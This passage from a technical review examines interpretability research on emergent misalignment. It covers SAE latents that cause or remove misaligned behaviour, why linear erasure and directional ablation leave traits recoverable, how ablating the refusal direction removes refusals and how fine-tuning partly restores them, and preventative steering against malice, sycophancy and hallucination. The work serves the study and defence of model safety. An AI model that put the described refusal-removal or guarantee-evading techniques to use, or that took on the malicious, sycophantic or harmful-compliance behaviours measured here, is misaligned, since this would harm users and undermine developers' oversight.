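- "What not to do" (#340), understatement (#249) and scathing reviews (#269), which Wang and colleagues relate more loosely to sarcasm.
- Conflict in fiction (#274), miscellaneous fiction (#401) and first-person narrative (#573).

The SAE found something that contrastive prompts would probably miss, since someone writing extraction prompts for malice would be unlikely to ask for sarcastic film reviews. The sarcasm latents point in similar but distinct directions, as one would expect if the SAE had split a broader concept.

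The latents also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire latent could cause them. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate latents #31 and #55, and fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tended to activate latent #249. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent, which is good evidence against treating emergent misalignment as one direction.

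There is also direct evidence of why fine-tuning would activate the toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original model, without any training, lowered the prediction loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct-advice ones.

### What the selection can lose

The SAE was trained on the base version of GPT-4o with pre-training text, while the misaligned models are fine-tuned chat models. The SAE may therefore have no latent for features that appeared only during chat training or the harmful fine-tuning. Such features would end up in the reconstruction error e or activate loosely related latents. Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay similar because the fine-tuning was short, and they suggest other tools, such as crosscoders, for longer training.

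Retraining the SAE would also change the list. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents recurred between two training runs on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan found that between 44% and 68% recurred in their models after removing the dominant direction. In their worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most worsened the model's predictions had no match in another run. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by activation increase instead, so that last result doesn't apply directly, but a second SAE might not contain the same ten latents.

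The ranking also depends on the choice of prompts. A latent that rises by 10 on one of the 44 prompts and stays unchanged on the rest has an average increase of 0.23, so it ranks below one that rises by 0.3 on every prompt. A latent for a context-gated trait may not rise at all if none of the prompts contains the right cue. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the evaluation prompts. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm latents stayed in the top 100, but "what not to do" fell to 795th place. The latents for conflict in fiction and first-person narrative dropped out of the top 1,000, so the researchers would not have steered with those two if they had used this ranking.

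It is harder to tell how many strong latents the cut-off at 1,000 excluded. All ten latents came from the top 573. If rank carried no information, the chance of that would be about 0.4%, so there were probably few strong latents just below the cut-off. But a ranking by activation measures only how latents respond to a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) finds that latents which respond to a concept are often poor at producing it, and that the effective ones have a clear influence on the output.

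Steering with one latent at a time also misses latents that work only in combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of steering latents separately predict the effect of steering them together on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Predictions from single latents left an estimated residual of 0.64, where zero is a perfect prediction, and including the effects of pairs reduced it to 0.39. A more accurate SAE doesn't necessarily predict joint effects better. Across six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with mistakes in predicting whether a joint effect would be positive or negative.

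Wang and colleagues also report that some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers although the toxic persona latent (#10) was not very active. These models were often incoherent too, and the researchers doubt that this was emergent misalignment. Whether or not it was, a monitor based on this latent would have missed those answers.

Ranking latents by how much their activation increased also discards every latent that became less active. If fine-tuning makes a model harmful partly by weakening its restraint, the ranking misses the latents that represent restraint, because they become less active.

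### The same search in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined both directions in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used rank-32 adapters to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Misalignment rates ranged from 16.7% to 35.0%. They compared each model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain, so that latents that only reflect medical or legal language would cancel out.

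For each domain, they examined the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most of these had no obvious connection to alignment. Among the rest, latents for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models. Latents for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

The researchers picked about 30 latents per model by reading short explanations of what activates them, and about 20% of these produced misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, a latent in Gemma 3 for a harmful jailbreak persona, raised misalignment to 62.1%, with just under 10% of answers incoherent, while fine-tuning that model had produced at most 35.0% misalignment. In Llama and Qwen, however, no single latent they tested matched the highest misalignment rate from fine-tuning. The best latents reached 24.6% in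 Llama and 16.3% in Qwen, compared with 27.1% and 26.7% from fine-tuning.

Choosing latents by their explanations is subjective and could miss harmful latents with harmless-sounding descriptions. To check this, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random latents each, drawn from the same pool of strongly shifted latents. The random latents produced almost no misalignment (0.06% to 0.20% on average at their best strengths), compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The explanations therefore seem useful, though this test also covers only one latent at a time.

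Either subtracting or adding latents could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting a latent for megalomaniacal declarations from Gemma 2 lowered misalignment from 27.5% to 0.4% in the medical model and to below 1% in the other two. Adding back latents that had fallen worked nearly as well. A latent for the assistant's statements about its role lowered Llama's medical rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, and one for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%. A search limited to rising latents would have missed both. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because they come from the best strength for each latent on the same eight questions used for scoring.

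The latents that cause misalignment most strongly aren't always the best at removing it, as the table shows for Gemma 3 27B. Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a latent had risen and how well it steered.

| Latent | Misalignment when added to the aligned model | Left in medical model after subtraction | Left in legal model | Left in security model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
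| None (no steering) | 0% | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Lethal force advocacy | 12.5% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| AI colonisation briefing | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |

For lethal force advocacy, slightly more than 10% of the answers behind the legal and security figures were incoherent. The jailbreak persona latent was by far the strongest cause of misalignment, but it left 64% of the legal model's misalignment in place. The latent for science-fiction scenarios about AI barely produced misalignment but removed most of it in all three models. A procedure like OpenAI's, which first keeps the latents that cause the most misalignment, could easily discard the science-fiction latent.

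Successfully repairing a model by steering against a latent is weak evidence that the latent carried the trait. Steering subtracts a fixed amount of the latent's direction at every token, regardless of how much fine-tuning added there, and a large enough push can suppress misalignment that reaches the output by another route. A stricter test would return the latent to its value in the well-behaved model, change nothing else, and measure how much misalignment remains.

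## What removing a direction guarantees

Unlike steering, directional ablation subtracts exactly as much of a direction as each activation contains. For a direction v of length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), the projection is 3 + 8 = 11, so h′ = (5, 10) − (6.6, 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). The projection of h′ onto v is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0. The component along v is completely removed, but the trait may remain. How much remains depends on what reads the activation next, and there is an exact answer for linear readers.

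### Why linear probes fail after ablation

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, adds a constant, and uses the result to predict whether the activation comes from text that shows the trait. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that such a probe can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, the mean activation is the same for text that shows the trait and text that doesn't. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function, including the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train probes.

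If the two class means coincide, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. A linear probe's average output on a class equals its output at the class mean, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation with its class mean cannot raise the loss. When the means are equal, the probe then gives both classes the same output, which is a constant guess. If the means differ, adding a small weight along the difference between them to the best constant guess lowers the cross-entropy loss.

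Now let m1 be the mean activation with the trait, m0 the mean without it, and v their difference scaled to length one. Ablation is linear, so it changes the means in the same way as it changes individual activations:

m1′ − m0′ = (m1 − m0) − ⟨m1 − m0, v⟩v = 0

The last step holds because m1 − m0 lies entirely along v. Ablating the mean difference therefore defeats every linear probe on the same data, in the sense of the theorem. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a fully trained probe must score at chance on the data used to compute the ablation, so its failure there is no evidence about new data. If a developer ablates a persona vector and a probe fails on the extraction answers, this confirms only that the ablation was computed correctly.

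Even on those answers, ablating a persona vector equalises only the means of the per-answer averages, because the vector is computed from those averages. The two means can still differ for a probe that reads single tokens, since it gives long answers more weight.

### Four points that a linear probe cannot separate

Suppose that activations have two entries. The model shows the trait at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and doesn't show it at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so there is no mean difference to ablate, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy loss assigns every point a probability of 50%. But the product of the two entries identifies the class without error, because it is 1 when the trait is present and −1 when it is absent.

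This example becomes a case of ablation if each point gets a third entry that is 1 with the trait and 0 without it. The mean difference is then (0, 0, 1). Ablating that direction removes the third entry and leaves the original four points, which still determine the trait exactly.

The example also shows why the theorem needs a convex loss. A line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four correctly, while a constant guess gets only two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss, but it shows that a linear classifier can still beat a constant guess on accuracy.

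Later layers of a language model can easily use what the probe misses, because they aren't linear. Many networks contain units that compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. If x and y are the two entries, then

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y)

equals 2 at both trait points and 0 at the other two. Two units are enough to recover the trait, and the layer can write the result into the residual stream as a new direction. From there on, even a linear probe could read it.

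Information that survives the ablation is more likely to matter after further training, because gradient descent can adjust later layers to respond to it if the training data reward the trait. Belrose and colleagues left open whether optimisers would get around a linear constraint by encoding the concept non-linearly. They also doubted that anyone could hide a concept from every non-linear predictor without damaging the activations, unless they knew in detail how the data were generated.

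### Other data and other layers

A trait can also remain linearly detectable after ablation if the data change. In the earlier example of cruelty and manipulation, ablation equalises the means only for the original mixture. On a set of purely manipulative answers, most of the manipulative mode remains, and a new linear probe would detect it.

Equal means over a whole dataset can also hide differences within parts of it. A study by He and colleagues examined this using chest X-rays that image models had converted into vectors. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to remove was whether the patient had a chest tube. After linear erasure, an attack on the whole dataset predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed who had a tube.

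He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the two labels are correlated. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 30% of those without, and an edit has made tubes linearly undetectable within each diagnosis. Let μ1 and μ0 be the mean vectors of patients with and without a collapsed lung. The overall means for patients with and without tubes then differ by (0.8 − 0.3)(μ1 − μ0). Tubes therefore remain linearly detectable across all patients unless μ1 = μ0, in which case a linear reader can no longer detect the collapsed lung either.

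The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning data in which malice is more common in medical answers than in other answers. An ablation that equalises the overall means of malicious and non-malicious answers must either remove the linear signal for "medical" or leave malice linearly readable within the medical answers, the other answers, or both.

The guarantee also applies only at the ablated layer, since later layers can write the direction back. Ablating at every layer could address this, but each edit changes the input to the following layers, so directions computed from the unedited model may no longer be the right ones. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased the concept one layer at a time, computing each new erasure from activations that already reflected the earlier edits.

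Belrose and colleagues tested erasure on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In LLaMA 7B, erasing this information at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24. They attribute the extra rise to damage to other useful features, so a large change in behaviour after an ablation can overstate how much the model relied on the concept.

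### Repeated projection and self-repair

Early work on erasure used many projections where one would have been enough. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier for a concept, projected out its direction, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated. They needed several rounds because a new classifier could often still recover the concept from other directions. This follows from the theorem, because a trained classifier's direction also depends on correlations between entries and so is usually not the mean difference. Projecting it out therefore leaves the means different.

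Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out the mean difference instead. For gender in word vectors, one such projection protected about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of the older method, and it disturbed the remaining space less. When Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of the older method to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model, it deleted 360 dimensions, and classifiers still did better than always guessing the most common class. For the same task, their own method deleted 17 dimensions.

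Other research found that models can partly compensate for an ablation without further training. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same with individual attention heads in several model families. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

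Part of this self-repair comes from how a model rescales the residual stream before producing its output, roughly by dividing it by its size. Removing a component reduces that size, so the rescaling enlarges everything else. Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the compensation to small sets of neurons that normally counteract earlier signals in the stream. These experiments removed whole components of the model, so they show that compensation is possible but not how strongly a model would compensate for losing one trait direction.

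The effect of removing a direction also depends on the size of the edit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures how a direction's total effect changes with the amount of intervention, and compares setting a component to zero with setting it to its dataset average. If a component normally lies between 6 and 8, setting it to zero moves it far outside its normal range. Setting it to 7 would remove the same information about the trait with much less disturbance.

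### Refusals that return after a weight edit

An ablation that runs alongside a model is easy for the next user to leave out, so developers can build it into the weights instead. Several matrices in the model write to the residual stream. Each adds Wz, where W is the matrix and z its input. Replacing W with

W′ = W − a · v(vᵀW)

removes a fraction a of everything that W writes along v. With a = 1 in every writing matrix, including the one that supplies the initial token vectors, nothing in the stream points along v. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction.

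Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive ordinary fine-tuning. They used five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and computed mean-difference directions at the last token of the user's message. In one experiment, they removed the direction for refusing harmful requests, using a = 1 in the three Llama models and weaker, layer-specific values in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. In the other, they amplified a direction for brevity, using layer-specific values because a = 1 throughout had produced degenerate text.

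They then trained all of each model's weights in one of two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset where they estimate about 0.1% of answers are refusals. The second was about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model gave harmful answers low scores. The two methods used different data, so the results don't show which generally changes an edit less.

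The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts, scored by a judge model. The last column is a control that received the same supervised training without being edited first.

| Model | Original | After edit | Edit, then supervised training | Edit, then RLHF | Supervised training, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
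| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 94% |

On average, supervised training undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusals, and RLHF undid 2%. SOLAR ended up slightly above its original refusal rate, which Glass and colleagues describe as a complete reversal. But the same training without the edit brought SOLAR to 79%, so the edit still seems to have had some effect.

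The brevity edit lasted better. It shortened answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and answers averaged 68.6 tokens after supervised training and 59.4 after RLHF. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contain some refusals but little that rewards long answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the share of refusals, and SOLAR's answers returned to their original length after supervised training.

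To find out whether training had reversed the edit, they compared the strength with which the matrices write along v before the edit, after it, and after fine-tuning:

ρ = (‖vᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖vᵀW_edited‖) / (‖vᵀW_original‖ − ‖vᵀW_edited‖)

A ρ of 0 means the edit is intact, and a ρ of 1 means writing along v has regained its original strength. After refusal ablation and supervised training, ρ averaged 0.010 and never exceeded 0.019. Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the 20 runs, according to a second measure that compares the whole weight update with the edit. Across those runs, ρ had no significant correlation with how much of the behaviour came back (r = 0.23).

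Fine-tuning did change the weights along v, 2.9 times as much as along random directions. But these changes had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the original pattern of writing along v, so they did little to restore it. Glass and colleagues conclude that the behaviour must have recovered through other pathways.

The measurements show that training did not restore the old weights, but they do not rule out that the model learned a new way to write along v. The vector vᵀW determines which inputs make the matrix W write along v. Suppose vᵀW originally has length 100, and a harmful prompt produces an input z of length 1 whose cosine with vᵀW is 0.05. W then writes 5 units along v. If ablation sets vᵀW to zero and training then gives it length 2 in the direction of z, W writes 2 units along v. In that case ρ would be only 0.02, although 40% of the original component would have returned on that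 prompt.

One could settle the question by measuring the fine-tuned model's projection onto v on harmful prompts, or by ablating v again to see whether refusals disappear. Glass and colleagues did not repeat the ablation, and they acknowledge they haven't traced how refusal returned. Their result is strong evidence that an intact weight edit doesn't guarantee the behaviour, but only suggestive evidence of a residual pathway.

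Projecting a subspace out of a model's weights may not remove it from the activations. Nadaf extracted a small persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and projected it out of matrices that write to the residual stream. When he repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the new subspace lay within the one he had projected out. Injecting it still made misaligned answers more likely, at the same dose as before the edit. Nadaf adds that the weight directions he edited overlapped with the ones that matter for misalignment only about as much as chance would predict, so a better-chosen edit might succeed.

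### How much a single direction can carry

By contrast, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Nadaf summarises, removed almost all emergent misalignment from a model by ablating one direction. They worked with low-rank fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and computed a mean-difference direction from a misaligned model at layer 24. Ablating it at every layer lowered that model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%.

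Ablating the direction at layer 24 alone lowered the misalignment rate only to 4%, about 24% of the rate without ablation. Ablating it at all layers left about 1.5% of that rate. Most of the misalignment that remained after the single-layer ablation must therefore have depended on the same direction at other layers.

The direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two other models fine-tuned on different data with different adapter settings. Directions computed separately from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers. But Soligo and colleagues cautioned that an effective single direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

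Their weight measurements complement those of Glass and colleagues. In a model with a rank-1 adapter, the adapter's update was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction (cosine 0.04), and ablating the direction from that update lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Later layers apparently converted the adapter's output into the direction that carried the behaviour.

Nadaf saw a similar gap between weights and activations during training. When he kept the writing matrices from updating along his persona subspace, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Blocking a direction in the weight updates evidently does not stop the model from using it, because changes in one layer can cause another layer's existing weights to produce it.

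Soligo and colleagues argued in a 2026 follow-up that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. This would explain why fine-tuning so often produces a similar direction. It would also mean that the common direction shows which route training tends to take, but not which routes remain once a developer has blocked that one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the direction is shared so widely. They found that the similarity between directions depends heavily on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average cosine between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice was 0.77, but between those from bad medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewriting the bad medical advice as code was enough to lower the cosine between its direction and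 the original's to 0.46.

Before ablation, the Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, which left 29% of the misalignment. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. This is one model with a low starting rate, but sampling noise in the insecure-code direction would more naturally explain a failed ablation than a threefold increase. A developer who expects one kind of bad data and gets another could increase misalignment by ablating the wrong direction.

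Soligo and colleagues also computed their direction from a model that was already misaligned, which a developer doesn't have before fine-tuning. Nadaf extracted his subspace from the original model, and projecting it out at three layers produced the 36% reduction mentioned earlier. The number of layers probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Soligo and colleagues got a reduction of about three quarters by removing their direction at a single layer. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and judges.

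Ablation works much better when it is active throughout fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt report that concept ablation fine-tuning removed all but roughly 10% of the misalignment from insecure code in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and all but roughly 17% in Mistral-Small-24B. The ablated directions came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

Nadaf's subspace worked even better when he projected it out during training. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. But the rate of harmful advice on questions from the training domain also fell, from 90% to zero, even though the model was being trained to give that advice. Since the model apparently never learned to give it, the experiment cannot show whether a model that did learn would have become broadly misaligned by another route.

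## Steering toward a trait during fine-tuning, and what is still learned

Ablation during fine-tuning removes a direction from the model. Preventative steering instead adds εv to the activations during training only, where v is the trait's persona vector, so that the weights have less of the trait to learn.

### Two routes and a counterweight

Grant and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 4,681 malicious answers the model had written under malicious prompts. They added the malice vector to every token at layer 20 while training an adapter for three epochs. They did not rescale the vector, so ε = 1 adds the full average difference between malicious and ordinary answers.

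A toy model shows what steering would do to a trait with two routes. Let a be the distance that fine-tuning moves the model along v, and let c be the distance it moves along another direction that also produces malice. Suppose the loss is

L = ½(a + ε − D)² + ½(c − E)²

where D and E are the distances that fit the data best. Training ends at a = D − ε and c = E. Once the developer removes the vector, the total malice is a + c = D + E − ε.

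With D = 1 and E = 2, ordinary fine-tuning produces a total of 3. Steering at ε = 1 keeps a at zero, as the usual explanation predicts, but c still reaches 2, so two thirds of the trait remains. Steering at ε = 3 brings the total to zero, with a = −2 and c = 2. The model has still learned the second route completely, and the negative value of a along v cancels it.

In the toy model, the outcome depends on ε and the data but not on where the model started, and the real experiments come close to this. Grant and colleagues took a model that had reached a malice score of 91.7 through fine-tuning and trained it on the same data again, this time with steering. At every strength they tried in both settings, steering lowered this model's score by nearly as much as it had reduced the original model's increase, with a difference of at most 2.8 points. If steering only removed the need to learn malice,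 the already malicious model should have stayed malicious, so steering evidently also pushes against the trait.

### How much malice gets through

The most informative dose curve comes from the runs with malicious answers in capital letters. The original model scored zero for malice, so the remaining share is the protected score divided by the unprotected one. (The 50.8% capitals given earlier for ε = 2 came from a separate set of questions.)

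| Steering strength ε | Malice score | Capital letters | Malice as share of unprotected | Capitals as share of unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% | 88% | 101% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% | 66% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% | 49% | 82% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% | 35% | 59% |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7% | 23% | 22% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% | 20% | 12% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% | 5% | 4% |
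| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% | 2% | 11% |

Up to ε = 1.5, the steering is selective, removing half of the malice and less than a fifth of the capitals. By ε = 2.5 it blocks both about equally, and at ε = 3 it blocks the capitals more than the malice.

At high strengths, steering can make malicious text harder to predict, so the usual explanation of how it protects the model also fails there. That explanation assumes that the vector makes such text easier to predict, leaving the weights less to learn. In three other models, steering at ε = 9 raised the loss on malicious answers by 3.3 to 7.3 nats per token. Even the smallest increase means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 27.

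At moderate strengths, the direction of the steering vector matters. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to talk like a pirate, the score was 95.2 without protection, 89.2 with a random vector and 2.5 with the pirate vector, with both vectors the same length (ε = 3). Under strong steering, the model may learn both malice and capitals as responses to the strange activations that steering creates, and revert when those activations disappear. If so, any vector might serve as the cue, which isn't what happened at moderate strength, though the change in context may still have contributed there.

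Steering protected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct better than the other three models. At ε = 9 its malice score was 2.8 in the main runs, compared with 12.7 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 22.8 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without protection, those three models scored between 90 and 93. Grant and colleagues set their steering layers by scaling from layer 20 of the 7B model, so searching for the best layer in each model might narrow the gap.

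The choice of judge affects scores most in the middle of the curve. GPT-4.1-mini, the main judge, was the most lenient of four judge models on a common pool of answers. Llama-3.3-70B rated some models with intermediate malice up to 31.9 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini did. But it never significantly reversed the order of two models that the main judge had separated, so the ranking of methods is much more reliable than individual scores such as 33.3.

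### Hallucination is much harder to block

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared steering with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include an explicit request for the unwanted trait. They used ε = 2 for every trait except hallucination, where they used ε = 9 based on their rule for matching the two methods. The first row comes from a repeat of the main malice run.

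| Trait | Original model | No protection | Steering | Inoculation | Remaining share, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 | 36% |
| Sycophancy | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 | 38% |
| Hallucination | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 | 83% |
| Pirate speech | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Answering in Spanish | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −2% |
| Capital letters | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
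| Optimism | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 | −93% |

(The share for optimism has a denominator of only 11 points, so its exact value means little.)

Steering eliminated the three style traits, but the model still learned more than a third of the malice and sycophancy and most of the hallucination. The style datasets contain harmless answers based on the model's own writing, and steering with the Spanish vector at ε = 2 raised the loss by 4.5 nats, which makes it a much stronger intervention than the same ε for malice. Because of these differences, the results don't establish that one vector can represent a style of speaking but not a kind of conduct.

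For hallucination, the steering may instead have been too weak, even at ε = 9. At that strength, the model still wrote 64.9% capitals when the training answers were in capitals, whereas the malice vector had blocked nearly all of them at ε = 6. Grant and colleagues also steered at layer 20, whereas Chen and colleagues had chosen layer 16 for hallucination in this model.

Tang and colleagues steered at layer 16, and the models still showed the trait. At a coefficient of 3, the highest they tried, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.3 for hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 94.6 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 70.0. Sycophancy scores ranged more widely, from 27.9 in Llama to 76.4 in the larger Qwen model. These are single runs at coarse intervals, but all three models scored high for hallucination.

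Preventative steering had a much larger effect on refusals, which it was not meant to change. Tang and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had badly damaged refusals, and steering with the hallucination vector restored most of them:

| Model | Harmful compliance without steering | At coefficient 3 | Hallucination score at coefficient 3 |
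|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

Most of this change happened at coefficients of 1.25 or below, where all three models still scored above 96 for hallucination. The steering was therefore strong enough to alter what the models learned, which is evidence against weak steering as the whole explanation. The hallucination vector may largely represent answering instead of declining. Training on answers that never admit ignorance would then push the model along that direction. Steering would block this change, but the model would still learn to invent details outside that direction. Tang and colleagues say only that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, and their experiments don't test anything more specific.

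The side effect isn't reliably beneficial. With sycophancy data, steering raised harmful compliance in Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compliance on HarmBench began and ended at 48%, while compliance with unsafe prompts from another test set, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Coherence held steady or rose slightly, and general knowledge (MMLU) changed little, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have missed the increases in compliance.

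### Steering at every layer

Chen and Arditi (2025), two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors, report a better result for hallucination in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off, each written as 20 different question-answer pairs. They reasoned that, to the model, an unfamiliar true fact resembles an invented one, so learning new facts might make it more likely to invent others.

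Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also raised the hallucination score. Adding the hallucination vector at all layers during training, with a coefficient of 1.25, kept the score at its original level of about 20. Accuracy on the new facts then reached only 79%, which is about a sixth less than the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector from the finished model instead required a coefficient of 2.0 to reach the same hallucination score, and accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%.

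This doesn't contradict the 86.0 from Grant and colleagues, because the training data were very different. Every answer in the new-fact data is true, so a model can fit the data perfectly without inventing anything, and hallucination is a by-product. In the other dataset, every answer is a hallucination. Developers can be more hopeful if their data resemble the new-fact data.

The number of steered layers may also matter. When Grant and colleagues steered at a single layer, the training signal opposed the trait only from that layer onward, so earlier layers could still learn to move along the trait direction. Steering at every layer extends the opposing signal to those earlier layers, but it also makes the total steering stronger, because each layer's addition carries forward into later layers.

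One experiment with malice gives a rough idea of the gain from steering at more layers. Steering at layer 20 alone with the malice vector at ε = 2 had left a malice score of 33.3. Steering at all 28 layers reduced the score to 13.0, using vectors that were derived from the effect of inoculation prompts and were similar to the malice vector (cosine 0.61 at layer 20). Because the vectors and the total dose both differed, the improvement may not come from the extra layers themselves.

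*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* also covers data that contain no bad trait, such as correct medical answers. On these data, steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. This fits the toy model, in which D = 0 gives a = −ε. With no trait in the data to absorb, the model learned only to offset the vector.

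### The gradient along the vector

The gradient gives a more direct view of what steering changes. For each token t, let

g_t = −∂L/∂h_t

Let g_t be the direction in which a small change to the activation at token t would lower the training loss fastest, and let v be the trait direction. The gradient cosine, C, is the average of cos(g_t, v) over tokens. When C is positive, the changes that lower the loss fastest point toward the trait on average, and when it is negative, they point away from it.

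On the malicious data, before any training, C along the malice vector at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was +0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with steering at ε = 2. Steering with a random vector of equal length had little effect on C along the malice vector. It produced a similar reversal along its own direction, but the data had exerted almost no pressure in that direction before steering.

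There is a simple reason for the reversal. Steering adds εv at every token, so by the chain rule

dL/dε = Σ_t ⟨∂L/∂h_t, v⟩ = −Σ_t ⟨g_t, v⟩

As long as adding more of v lowers the loss, the summed gradient points toward the trait. The sum is zero at the value of ε with the lowest loss. Above that value, the steering is stronger than what best fits the data, so training pushes the model away from the trait. C tracks this sum only approximately, because it weights all tokens equally, regardless of gradient size.

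For malice, C crosses zero at about ε = 0.56, but the model still learned 88% of the malice at ε = 0.5 and about two thirds at ε = 1. If the vector captured everything the model learns about malice from the data, steering near ε = 0.56 should have prevented nearly all of the learning. As in the toy model with a large E, cancelling the initial pressure along v leaves plenty for the model to learn in other directions, and protection becomes strong only at steering strengths well above that point.

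C takes little compute to calculate, and Grant and colleagues propose it as a check before training. In an earlier version of their paper, C correctly predicted that a malice vector would give some protection against sycophancy but a sycophancy vector would give little against malice. Even at high strengths, the sycophancy vector reduced malice only to 81.2, from 90.8 without protection.

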